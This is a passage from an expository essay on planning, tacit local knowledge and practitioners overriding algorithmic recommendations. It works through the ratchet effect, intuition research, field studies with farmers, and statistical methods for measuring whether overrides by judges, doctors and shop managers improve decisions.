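Other obstacles would remain even with very fast computers. Linear programming assumes that costs are proportional to output, so half a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk would cost half as much as a whole one. Real production is full of fixed costs, and Shalizi notes that no general method quickly finds the best plan when a problem includes them. Somebody also has to decide how much each good is worth, such as 5 for a sheet and 2 for a towel. A private mill can use its selling prices, but a national planner sets those prices, so the values in $c$ have to come from politics.

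### Getting truthful reports

People who supply the facts can gain by hiding them. Soviet planners raised a factory's target after it met or beat the old one. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models the dilemma this creates for a manager, since a better result brings a reward now but a harder target later. Managers therefore hold back, which economists call the ratchet effect.

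Suppose a factory can make 120 tractors in an ordinary year and 110 in a bad one. The manager gets a bonus of 1,000 roubles for meeting the target and 50 more for each tractor above it. The first target is 100, and after that the planners set it at the factory's highest output so far. Over three years, only the second is bad.

| Year | Capacity | Full effort: target, output, bonus | Holding back: target, output, bonus |
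|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100, 120, 2,000 | 100, 110, 1,500 |
| 2 | 110 | 120, 110, 0 | 110, 110, 1,000 |
| 3 | 120 | 120, 120, 1,000 | 110, 110, 1,000 |
| Total | 350 | 350 tractors, 3,000 roubles | 330 tractors, 3,500 roubles |

The manager earns 500 roubles more by holding back, and the country gets 20 fewer tractors. Every output figure the planners receive is accurate, but they never learn that the factory can make 120 tractors. Neither faster computers nor more frequent output reports would reveal this. A meter on the machines might reveal it, but only until the manager learned to hide the spare capacity by running them slowly.

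Economists have designed payments that make it in people's interest to be honest, but these work only under restrictive assumptions. Fernández Salguero found that a penalty for exaggeration made lying unprofitable in a simulation. However, the simulation gave the auditor an independent estimate of the truth, which a planner usually lacks.

The ratchet effect also depends on how an organisation treats good results. In an experiment, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval's *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* found a clear ratchet effect when employers did not have to compete for workers, but competition nearly eliminated it. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, surveyed managers in real firms annually from 2011 to 2019. Firms raised targets after a good year, but the managers then found the new targets easier to reach. This pattern was stronger where firms could make credible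 long-term commitments. It suggests that a firm can learn from good results without punishing the people who produce them, although the study covered high-level managers, and shop staff may have less reason to trust such commitments.

### Using knowledge that nobody can state

Hayek thought that some local knowledge could never enter into statistics. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that machine learning weakens this objection, since trained models can pick up unstated skills. They work out the consequences for a firm with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a small café chain. If only the managers can hold the local knowledge, the chain does better when they own the cafés, since they then have more reason to learn what their customers want. If AI lets headquarters acquire that knowledge, central ownership is better whenever

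$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and $\alpha$ is the share of that value the manager could get without headquarters. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, central ownership is better when joint direction raises the value by more than 60 per cent.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model assumes that AI makes local knowledge transferable, so it cannot be evidence that AI does so. Their evidence comes from examples such as Walmart's sales data and systems that match people at recognising images. They concede that people keep an advantage in physical skills and in rare cases with little data, but expect it to shrink. The case for overrides is strongest in those rare cases, because broken-leg cues are rare by definition.

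Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, objects that people at headquarters hold much of the tacit knowledge. They have the skills in marketing and managing supplies, while a franchise manual already spells out many of the decisions made in a café. If AI gave a restaurant owner good demand forecasts, the owner might not need the chain. Both accounts are plausible, and which one applies depends on who gets access to the models and the data.

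Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, are less optimistic about what happens to people once models have captured such knowledge. They argue that machine learning extends the bureaucratic classification that Scott described, though they accept that it discards much less information. Netflix, for example, sorts its viewers into more than two thousand groups and moves them between groups as their tastes change. But people often can't see the new categories. When American lenders refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, anyone could see this on a map and protest. Applicants have little basis for contesting a credit score that depends partly on their phone's average battery level.

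Their essay gives examples but no measurements, so it does not establish how often such categories are wrong. It does identify a problem that a more accurate model can still have. A grower can see that a soil map leaves out a wet corner and tell the adviser. But if a model has grouped the field with others using dozens of signals, the grower may know that the recommended rate is wrong without being able to say what the model missed.

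### Why Scott distrusted large markets too

Scott's argument closely resembles Hayek's, and DeLong complains that Scott doesn't acknowledge this. Scott's index lists Hayek six times, but the book never cites Hayek's 1945 essay or mentions Mises. DeLong suspects that Scott feared readers would take him for a champion of free markets.

Scott said he kept his distance because he believed that large companies destroy metis much as states do. His examples include tomatoes bred for machine picking and hybrid seed that farmers can't save and replant. DeLong replies that people bought the tasteless tomatoes because they were cheap. Farrell and Fourcade mention a case that fits Scott's view better, in which American grain buyers created grades that favoured themselves over farmers. Farmers with several buyers nearby can avoid a bad grading system by selling to someone else, but those with only one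 buyer in reach are not much freer than the Tanzanian villagers who could not avoid a bad site.

### Inside one firm or service

Market economies contain a great deal of planning. Shalizi uses the economist Herbert Simon's image of a visitor from Mars, who would see most people in both America and the Soviet Union working inside organisations where bosses give orders. Part of Hayek's knowledge problem therefore exists inside any large firm.

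Better data and computing reduce the computational part of the planner's problem the most. A chain with 500 shops and 20,000 products has 10 million shop-product combinations to plan, about as many as desktop software could handle in minutes in 2012. Fixed delivery costs make the problem harder, but a firm can usually accept a good plan that is not the best one. A firm can also measure success by profit, while a court has no such measure, because a bail system has to weigh time in jail against possible crimes. More computing power won't determine how much weight each should get.

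Other difficulties remain even with better data and computing. The ordering software may not know that roadworks will close the street outside a shop next week. It may also miss something in the customers' behaviour that the manager has noticed but can't describe. And a manager who shows that the shop can run on less stock may get less next season, so a firm that uses overrides to tighten targets gives its staff a reason to stop making informative overrides.

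Hayek's argument also gives practitioners a reason to take recommendations seriously. A shop manager who orders extra umbrellas may not know that forty other shops want them too. The recommendation can reflect that wider shortage, much as the price of tin does. But the price of tin also changes when buyers act on what they know, whereas a recommendation changes in response to overrides only if its designers feed them back into the system.

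## Telling useful local knowledge from habit, error and self-interest

A shop manager who doubles the umbrella order may know that a festival is coming to the park across the road, or may just remember running out last Saturday. Head office sees the same order either way, so it can't learn anything from the order without finding out why the manager placed it.

### Why practitioners override

A practitioner can have good reason to override a model that lacks a relevant fact, is wrong for this kind of case or optimizes the wrong objective. An override can also come from habit, overreaction to a vivid recent event, random inconsistency or self-interest.

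| Reason | Example | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | A shop manager orders more because of a festival next door | Someone else can confirm the fact, and the model's data omit it |
| Model wrong for this kind of case | A nurse ignores a score built on adult patients when treating a newborn | The model errs in the same direction in similar cases |
| Wrong objective | A grower chooses a safer crop over one with a higher average profit | The practitioner accepts the forecast but not the choice |
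| Habit | A grower spreads the rate a parent used | The decision stays the same when conditions change |
| Vivid recent event | A judge sets higher bail after a released defendant commits a notorious crime | Overrides jump after the event, then fade |
| Random inconsistency | A doctor reads the same X-ray differently on Monday and Thursday | Answers differ when the same case comes up twice |
| Private interest | A driver skips a muddy field because the job pays by the hectare | Overrides tend to benefit the person making them |

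An override can have more than one of these reasons. The manager may be right about the festival and still order four times as many umbrellas as needed. It can also be hard to tell a wrong objective from private interest. A system that maximises average profit has the wrong objective for a grower who owns the farm and picks the safer crop because one bad year could mean bankruptcy. A hired farm manager who picks the same crop to protect an annual bonus is acting out of private interest.

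Inconsistency is easy to miss because each decision looks reasonable on its own. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein describe a study by Lewis Goldberg, who asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality tests. He then built a formula for each clinician that imitated how that person weighed the test scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The formulas contained no extra knowledge, so they probably did better because they applied each clinician's own weighting more consistently.

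### When to trust a hunch

Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein studied fire commanders whose quick decisions usually worked. They expected to disagree, but agreed on two conditions for trusting a practitioner's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the signs a person can pick up are reliably connected to what happens next, and the person must have had a good chance to learn those connections through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck, as in poker, where skill improves a player's odds but good players still lose many hands.

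People also have intuitions when these conditions don't hold, and those feel just as convincing, so a practitioner's confidence is poor evidence for an override. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he understood each one, and he kept feeling this even when results from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless.

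Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease.

Irrigation decisions meet both conditions fairly well. A manager may decide thirty times in a season whether to water a field, soil dries in a fairly regular way, and the manager can check with a spade within a day or two whether the water reached the roots. But the feedback is better for some errors than for others. A crop that is short of water visibly wilts, while too much water may only wash nitrogen below the roots, which is harder to notice. Many crops also droop on hot afternoons even in moist soil and recover by evening, so a manager who waters every drooping field will see these crops recover and may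 wrongly credit the watering.

A judge setting bail gets much worse feedback. News of a missed court date may arrive months later or go to a different judge, and nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A 1992 review by James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein cite, put court judges among the professionals who performed poorly despite their experience, while livestock judges, soil judges and grain inspectors did well. The review compared whole professions, so it is only indirect evidence about bail, but it is still a reason to give little weight to a judge's feeling about a defendant's manner. The two conditions apply only to hunches. A judge needs no special intuition to rely on a hospital record showing that a defendant missed court because they were in hospital that day.

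A once-a-year planting decision fails mainly on feedback. Suppose that planting a week earlier would raise the average yield by 3 per cent, and that yields vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 15 per cent. A grower who plants early in half of $n$ years and late in the other half can estimate the difference with a standard error, in percentage points, of

$$\frac{2 \times 15}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{30}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

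The gain doesn't reach twice the standard error until $n$ is 400, but a long career has about 40 seasons. Growers could learn much faster by planting strips on both dates in the same field, because the strips share most of the year's weather. If the difference between strips has a standard deviation of 5 per cent, about eleven years would be enough, or fewer if neighbours pooled their results.

The same grower decides on many spring mornings whether the soil will bear a tractor, and learns from the ruts that day whether the decision was right. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill fractionated expertise, and believe most professionals have it. A grower may therefore deserve trust about whether the ground is fit, but not about whether early planting pays.

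### What experienced farmers notice and overlook

Sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, had this kind of uneven expertise. Rain after the Chernobyl accident in 1986 left radioactive caesium on their hills, and in June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. Officials expected the ban to last three weeks, but some restrictions lasted until 2012. The officials' scientists had assumed that the soil would soon lock the caesium away, as clay does, but in the acid, peaty soils of the hills the grass kept taking it up and the sheep kept eating it.

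The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and described the episode in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992). Officials had advised them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer. The farmers knew there was too little of this grass and using it up would leave them short later. When one expert suggested feeding the sheep straw, they replied that hill sheep would not eat it. To test whether bentonite, a clay mineral, would keep caesium out of the grass, scientists also fenced sheep into treated and untreated plots. The farmers objected that sheep accustomed to the open hill would lose condition in a pen, which would spoil the comparison. The scientists later abandoned the experiment.

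The farmers were right about grazing, which they saw every day, but they had no way to detect the scientists' most damaging mistake, which was about soil chemistry. Many farmers also suspected that the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant, the site of a serious fire in 1957. They were partly right, since Wynne reports that scientists eventually attributed only about half of it to Chernobyl and the rest to sources including weapons tests and the fire, but the farmers could not have measured how much came from each source. Wynne studied why the farmers distrusted the scientists and did not count how often the farmers' own claims were wrong, so his study doesn't show how reliable they were overall.

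Experience can also fail where feedback is good. Kahneman and Klein expect people to find simple, reliable signs if they have enough practice and quick results. Seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia had both. They tie pieces of the last harvest, called pods, to lines in shallow water and harvest again after five or six weeks. Yet most overlooked an important factor, the size of the pods. *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) surveyed 489 of these farmers, who had grown seaweed for 18 years on average. Almost all could say how far apart they set their lines, but 86 per cent could not say how big their pods were, and 87 per cent would not guess the best size.

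The researchers then ran trials with 117 of the farmers on their own plots. In one version, 65 farmers cut pods as usual, and the team sorted them into small, medium and large before planting. The typical farmer could have earned an estimated 7 per cent more by using only the best of the three sizes. In the other version, 52 farmers planted pods of set weights across a wider range, and the estimated gain was 38 per cent. These figures are probably too high, because the best size in a single harvest may have done well partly by chance, and because the estimates don't allow for prices falling if everyone grew more. But in the wider trial, pod size clearly affected the yield on every farmer's plot. Farmers did pay attention to spacing, and they were already doing well on it. Most left about 15 centimetres between pods, which worked better than 20 centimetres for four farmers in five.

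The farmers were present for the planting, weighing and harvesting, but taking part in the trial did not measurably change their pod size. The researchers then gave each farmer a table showing which size had done best on their own plot. Pod size then rose by about 7 grams relative to a control group, from an average of roughly 100 grams. That estimate is imprecise, but the response clearly differed from the one before the farmers saw the table. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the farmers had lacked attention rather than data. Before the trial, every harvest produced useful evidence because the farmers cut pods of many sizes, but they did not keep track of which size went where.

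Asking practitioners what they currently do is therefore an easy first check. Someone who doesn't know their own pod size has probably not learned its effect. Skilled people sometimes can't describe what they do either, but their actions should still follow some pattern. These farmers' pods varied widely within a single plot, which looks more like inattention than tacit skill. A single official pod size would not have solved the problem either, because large pods did best for about half of the farmers in the sorting trial and small ones for about 30 per cent.

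### Disagreements about the objective

Any seaweed farmer benefits from more pod weight, but people may disagree about what counts as poverty. In *Targeting the Poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) worked with the Indonesian government to compare three ways of choosing who should receive a single payment of about $3, a little more than a day's wage. They randomly assigned each of 640 neighbourhoods to one method. In the first, officials recorded 49 facts about each household, such as its roof, motorbike and schooling, and a formula turned these into a poverty score. In the second, residents met and ranked every household from richest to poorest by placing name cards along a string. The third combined the two.

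Beforehand, the researchers had surveyed a sample of households about their spending, and asked them to rate their own poverty and rank their neighbours in private. These answers gave them several measures for judging each method.

| Measure | Score | Meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly included or left out, judged by consumption | 30% | 33% |
| Rank correlation with consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 |
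| Rank correlation with neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Rank correlation with households' own ratings | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The score did slightly better on consumption, the government's measure, and the meeting did better on the villagers' own measures. A meeting of neighbours would be expected to agree with what neighbours said in private, so the households' ratings of themselves are a fairer test. The meeting did better on those too, and it led to about 60 per cent fewer complaints.

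The residents' private rankings helped predict a household's consumption even after the researchers accounted for the facts in the formula, so the residents knew things that the score missed. But they also considered widows poorer than other people with the same consumption, and big families better off than small ones with the same consumption per person. Alatas and colleagues conclude that the residents mostly had a different idea of poverty, one that gave weight to what a household could earn. More data on consumption would not show whose idea is right.

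The experiment also tested for self-interest and fatigue. In half of the neighbourhoods that held meetings, only a few people chosen by the local head could attend, which made it easy for leaders to favour their friends. The error rate was the same as in the other half. Where the meeting alone decided, leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to receive money than where the score decided. Larger or regular payments might tempt people more. Meetings lasted well over an hour and a half on average, so the researchers randomised the order of the cards to see whether concentration slipped. Where the meeting's ranking was final, errors were about 6 percentage points more common for the last household considered than for the first, though this difference could be due to chance.

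In the combined method, residents ranked everyone and officials then applied the score to the households at the bottom of the ranking. Judged by household consumption, this method was no more accurate than the meeting alone, and households were no more satisfied with it than with the score alone. Applying the score after the ranking mainly guarded against favouritism, which was not a problem here.

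### Questioning an override

Asking practitioners directly for their reasons often doesn't work. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how. The researchers took them through particular cases in detail and drew out a list of signs. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital later confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme.

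The same approach can work for a single override. The interviewer asks what the practitioner noticed and what they would have needed to see to follow the recommendation. Someone records the answer before the outcome is known, checks whether the model already has the information, and asks who gains from the override.

Suppose an irrigation system recommends 25 millimetres of water for a potato field on Tuesday evening, and the hired manager cancels it. The manager first says the field "looked fine". When asked what they saw, the manager remembers that the wheel tracks were still wet from Monday's storm and that the farm's rain gauge had collected 18 millimetres. The manager writes this down the same evening, along with a prediction that the soil at root depth will still be moist on Thursday. If nobody had asked until the following week, the manager might have remembered whichever reason best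 fitted the result.

The system takes its rainfall figures from a weather station 12 kilometres away, which recorded no rain on Monday, so the model's calculation leaves out the storm. If the system had used the farm's own gauge, the 25 millimetres would already have allowed for the storm, and cancelling would have counted the rain twice.

The manager was right about the rain, but that justifies only part of the override. The system estimated that the soil was 25 millimetres short of water. If all the rain soaked in, the shortfall on Tuesday was only 7 millimetres. A crop that uses 6 millimetres a day would bring it back to 25 by Friday, so the manager had good reason to postpone watering for three days. Instead, the manager left the field until its next regular slot a week later, when the shortfall would be 49 millimetres.

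Watering on Tuesday would have meant moving pipes until ten at night for no extra pay, while the owner would bear any loss of yield from waiting. That gives the owner a reason to check the manager's claim against the gauge, but not to reject it. The late shift might explain why the manager was happy to wait a week when the rain justified only three days. The owner can connect the gauge to the system so that nobody has to correct for local storms by hand. The owner should also keep the record, because it takes many such cases to estimate whether this manager's overrides help.

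## Measuring whether overrides improve decisions

Override value is the average gain or loss from overriding recommendations instead of following them in the same cases. Calculating it requires knowing how the rejected recommendation would have turned out. This is usually easy for a forecast, because both the system's forecast and the person's can be compared with the actual result. It is much harder for an action such as jailing a defendant, because nobody sees what would have happened if the defendant had been released.

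### Forecasts

Many companies use software to produce a first forecast of demand, which their planners then adjust, as Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues describe in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. Suppose the system forecasts sales of $m$, the manager changes this to $h$, and the shop sells $y$. The gain from the adjustment is the system's absolute error minus the adjusted forecast's absolute error:

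$$v = |y-m| - |y-h|.$$

Override value is the average of $v$ over all adjusted items. In this invented week, the shop manager knows about the festival in the park and also slightly raises four other forecasts.

| Item | System forecast | Adjusted forecast | Sales | System error | Adjusted error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | 40 | 120 | 130 | 90 | 10 | +80 |
| Milk | 200 | 210 | 198 | 2 | 12 | −10 |
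| Bread | 150 | 160 | 149 | 1 | 11 | −10 |
| Shampoo | 30 | 36 | 29 | 1 | 7 | −6 |
| Batteries | 50 | 58 | 52 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Average | | | | 19.2 | 9.2 | +10 |

Four of the five adjustments increased the error, yet the average error fell by more than half. Without the umbrellas, the average gain would be −7.5, so the value of the manager's adjustments depends on how often events like a festival occur. If head office had ignored every adjustment smaller than 20 units, the average gain would have been 16. But that threshold is based on these same results, so head office would have to test it on later weeks.

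*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. That share doesn't measure how much firms gained or lost overall, so counting the adjustments that helped can give the wrong answer.

Even forecasts can be hard to score if they determine how much a shop stocks. If the shop had stocked only the 40 umbrellas the system forecast, it would have sold 40, and the forecast would have looked perfect. The manager's adjustment would then have scored −80 instead of +80. A shop therefore needs to record when its shelves were empty.

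### Actions and selective outcomes

For an action, let $Y_i(h)$ be the outcome of case $i$ under the practitioner's decision and $Y_i(a)$ the outcome under the recommendation, with higher numbers being better. Over $n$ overrides, the override value is

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Y_i(h)-Y_i(a)\right].$$

This equals $pG-(1-p)L$, the gains from justified overrides minus the losses from the others. It is difficult to measure because of the problem of selective outcomes. People observe only the result of the action taken, so $Y_i(a)$ is missing for every override.

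In bail decisions, this hides mistaken detentions more than mistaken releases, so a judge who wants few visible mistakes has a reason to override the algorithm in favour of detention.

Comparing overridden cases with accepted ones can give the wrong answer about whether overrides improve decisions. Suppose a system recommends sending 1,000 emergency patients home, and doctors override it by admitting 100 of them. The hospital can't tell from its records how many of the 1,000 would have had complications if everyone had gone home.

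| | Patients | Complications recorded | If all had gone home: overrides help | If all had gone home: overrides harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 900 | 45 (5%) | 45 | 45 |
| Overridden | 100 | 20 (20%) | 30 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 65 | 75 | 57 |

The overridden patients had four times the complication rate, but this doesn't show that the overrides were harmful, because doctors admit people who seem ill. Of the 100 patients, 20 had complications. If 30 would have had them at home, the overrides prevented 10. If only 12 would have, admission caused 8, perhaps through infections caught in hospital. The hospital's records would be the same in both cases.

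Without further assumptions, any number of the 100, from none to all, might have had complications at home, so the overrides could have caused as many as 20 complications or prevented as many as 80. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) applied limits of this kind to bail judges and found that the share who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 per cent.

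Statistical adjustment for recorded facts, such as age and blood pressure, removes only part of the problem because it can't account for information that only the doctors have. It is therefore least reliable for the overrides with the best reasons behind them.

### Randomising who may override

The most direct way to measure whether overrides improve decisions is to randomize whether they take effect. When a doctor enters an override, the software randomly either carries it out or enforces the algorithm's recommendation. Randomization makes the two groups of cases alike on average, even in facts that only the doctor knows, so the difference in their outcomes estimates the value of the overrides.

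A hospital could not ethically send home a patient whom the doctor believes to be in danger, so a trial that ignored half of doctors' overrides would have to exempt such patients. It would then leave out the overrides most likely to matter. Doctors might also exaggerate the danger to get an exemption, or take less care over their overrides if they knew that half would be ignored.

A hospital could instead randomly choose the patients for whom doctors may override recommendations. This is simpler to run, but it makes the average effect smaller because doctors accept most recommendations. If the overrides help as much as in the table, complications would fall from 7.5 to 6.5 per cent of all patients. The hospital would need about 10,400 patients for that difference to reach twice its standard error. If it randomised only whether to allow the overrides doctors requested, it would be comparing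 complication rates of 30 and 20 per cent, and about 300 overrides from 3,000 patients would be enough.

Growers can test an override more easily, by comparing their own rate with the recommended one in strips of the same field, as they can with planting dates.

### Randomising who sees the recommendation

Where the law requires a human to decide, researchers can still randomise whether that person sees a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial covered 1,891 first arrests, and in each case the judge either required cash bail or released the defendant on a signed promise to return.

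They could not tell which defendants would have behaved well without cash bail, but they could work out how the number of unnecessary bail decisions changed. Suppose that there are 1,000 defendants in each group, and that 600 are released on a promise and behave well when the judge sees no recommendation, but only 570 when the judge sees one. Randomisation makes the groups alike, so about the same number in each would behave well if released. About 30 more such people must therefore have faced bail in the second group. If $FP$ is the share of defendants given bail unnecessarily, $TN$ the share released who behave well, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the recommendation, then

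$$FP_1-FP_0 = TN_0-TN_1.$$

Showing the judge the algorithm's recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate. This result measures whether recommendations help the judge, not whether the judge's overrides are better than the recommendations. The algorithm never set bail alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only estimate upper and lower bounds on how well it would have performed. These bounds are narrower when the judge and algorithm agree more often. Here they were narrow enough to show that always following the algorithm would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail.

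The method assumes that the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which would be false if the judge told them their scores. It also assumes that seeing a recommendation in one case does not affect the judge's decision in the next. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt this second assumption because people like to decide consistently. The Dane County trial had one judge, who saw scores only in even-numbered cases. Suppose a judge pays attention to scores only if more than 60 per cent of cases have them. A trial that showed scores in half the cases would find no effect, even though the judge would use them if every case had one.

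Ben-Michael and colleagues limited their analysis to first arrests to make the assumption more credible, and they cite evidence from the trial consistent with it. A stronger check would provide recommendations in a different share of cases for each judge, which requires many judges.

### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Courts that assign judges in rotation create something close to an experiment, because each judge gets a similar mix of defendants but releases a different share of them. Angelova and colleagues used this variation to estimate how defendants would have behaved if the algorithm had decided whom to release.

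Suppose that an algorithm would release the 80 per cent of defendants with the lowest risk scores. Judges who release 80, 90 and 95 per cent of this low-score group find that 8, 9 and 9.5 per cent of those they release miss court or commit a crime. Extending the line to a release rate of 100 per cent gives 10 per cent, the estimated misconduct rate if everyone in the group went free. Now take a judge who also releases 80 per cent of all defendants, but not the same ones, and whose released defendants have a misconduct rate of 12 per cent. This judge's choices add 2 percentage points. In general, the measure for judge $j$ is

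$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)},$$

where $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the people the judge releases and $M_{s(j)}$ is the estimated rate for the algorithm at the same release rate. A positive number means the judge did worse.

Keeping the release rate equal separates skill from leniency. A judge who ranks defendants just as the algorithm does, and overrides it only to release more people, scores zero. The measure therefore doesn't show whether releasing more people would be wise. On this measure, most judges in the study did worse than the algorithm and a minority did better.

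The estimate depends on how the line is extended beyond the data. A straight line gave a misconduct rate of 14.7 per cent for all defendants, while a method that relied more on the most lenient judges gave 13.5 per cent. The study's main conclusion held either way. The design also assumes that the rota is close to random and that misconduct is the right measure of success. It needs many people deciding cases from a shared pool, so it suits courts and emergency departments better than farms, where each grower has the same fields every year.

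### Recording the judgement first

A recommendation can change the judgement that researchers want to evaluate. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommending leniency made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in marginal cases. One possible reason is that judges can defend a decision more easily if they followed the recommendation and the defendant reoffends. A judge's decision after seeing a recommendation may therefore reflect pressure to avoid blame as well as knowledge of the case.

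If practitioners log their judgement before seeing the recommendation, the record also includes cases where they disagreed with the system but followed it anyway. For forecasts, an organisation can then score the person alone, the system alone and the final forecast. For actions, the outcome of the option not taken is still unknown, so the organisation would need to combine the log with one of the other methods.

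Logging takes time, and people who know that a recommendation is coming may put little thought into their first answer. Others may stick to it just because they wrote it down. Some knowledge comes to mind only after people see a recommendation. A grower might not think of the flooding corner until they see a recommendation of 180 kilograms for the whole field.

### Pairing cases that look the same to the model

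*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) tests whether practitioners use relevant information that the model's inputs leave out. Suppose two patients have identical recorded data, and a doctor admits one and sends the other home. If the doctor is guessing, the two patients are equally likely to turn out to need care, but if the doctor has noticed something relevant, the admitted patient is more likely to need it.

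The test finds many such pairs and counts the errors in the doctors' real decisions. For each pair, a computer then tosses a virtual coin and swaps the two decisions if it lands heads. It counts the errors in this shuffled version and repeats the process, say 1,000 times. The result is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{shuffled versions with fewer errors than the real decisions}}{\text{all shuffled versions}},$$

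with a coin toss to settle ties. A small $\tau$ means that doctors without extra information would rarely have done so well.

Alur and colleagues applied this to 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding at three hospitals. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers counted a patient as needing admission if they required urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

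The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts. Swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair changes the number of errors only if the two patients differed in both decision and outcome, which was true of 44 pairs. In 42 of these, the doctors had admitted the patient who turned out to need it. If they had chosen by coin flip, they would have gotten at least 42 right far less than once in a billion tries. The doctors may have used information that the score leaves out, such as whether a patient took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely.

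This is strong evidence that the doctors' decisions contained extra information, but it doesn't prove that their overrides help on average. Alur and colleagues construct an example in which an expert sees an extra fact but uses all the facts so crudely that an algorithm still predicts better. The result also doesn't prove that doctors need discretion. If their advantage comes from asking about blood thinners, the hospital can add that question to the form. Since the pairs pool many doctors' decisions, we also can't tell from the result which doctors have the extra information.

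The decision to admit a patient may also have affected the outcome. A patient in hospital is more likely to get urgent treatment than one at home, and someone who bled at home and recovered might leave no record. The admitted patient in a pair would then more often count as needing care, even if the doctor had guessed. Alur and colleagues think this is a smaller problem here, because a different specialist usually decided on treatment and the data include returns to hospital, but their test does not correct for it.

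A negative result can mean there were too few informative pairs. With 100 pairs, only six were informative, and $\tau$ was 0.061, slightly too high to rule out chance by the usual standard. A model with hundreds of inputs may have no identical pairs at all. Researchers can pair cases by the model's prediction instead, but then a positive result may mean only that doctors use the recorded facts better than the model does.

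A follow-up paper, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), uses human judgement to separate cases that algorithms can't tell apart. It found that this could improve predictions for kinds of cases that can be identified in advance, even where the algorithm was better than people on average. A hospital could use such results to decide where to allow overrides.

### Measures that mislead

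Organisations can easily track the override rate because the software records every override, but the rate alone doesn't show whether overrides improve decisions. A high rate may mean that staff are stubborn or that the model is poor, and a low rate may mean that nobody is checking the model's output. Angelova and colleagues found no significant relationship between how often a judge overrode the algorithm and how well the judge did.

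Agreement with the model is also a poor measure of whether a judge improves decisions, because a judge who copied every recommendation would agree with all of them without improving on any. In the Dane County trial, seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points but did not measurably improve decisions.

Accuracy is a misleading measure when some errors are worse than others. In the bleeding study, a rule that admitted only patients who scored above 7 would have made the right decision for 79 per cent of patients, while the doctors did so for 55 per cent. But the rule would have sent home 27 per cent of the patients who needed care (roughly 410 people), compared with about 1 per cent (roughly 15 people) for the doctors. It would also have avoided about 1,260 unnecessary admissions.

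Ben-Michael and colleagues handle unequal errors by weighting them:

$$R = FN + \ell\,FP.$$

In the hospital example, $FN$ is the number of patients wrongly sent home, $FP$ the number admitted unnecessarily, and $\ell$ the harm of an unnecessary admission as a fraction of the harm of wrongly sending someone home. The doctors do better than the rule when $\ell$ is below about 0.31, or when wrongly sending someone home is more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary admission. Most people would probably agree that it is. A more cautious rule, which admits everyone who scored above 1, comes much closer to matching the doctors. It sends home about 2 per cent of those who needed care and classifies about 60 per cent of all patients correctly.

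For a grower, the outcome to measure is profit, not the distance in kilograms from the best fertiliser rate. Spreading 30 kilograms too little can lose grain worth far more than the fertiliser wasted by spreading 30 kilograms too much.

### How few overrides one person makes

Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for single judges are generally too imprecise to identify reliably who did well. Their 37,855 cases, from almost three and a half years, were spread over 62 judges, who overrode the algorithm in 18 per cent of them, an average of about 110 overrides per judge. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, also notes the small number of judges and describes the evidence on why some judges do better as suggestive.

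Suppose one emergency doctor asks for 100 overrides, and the software randomly carries out 50. If the true complication rates are 20 per cent with the override and 30 per cent without it, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{50}+\frac{0.3\times0.7}{50}} \approx 0.086,$$

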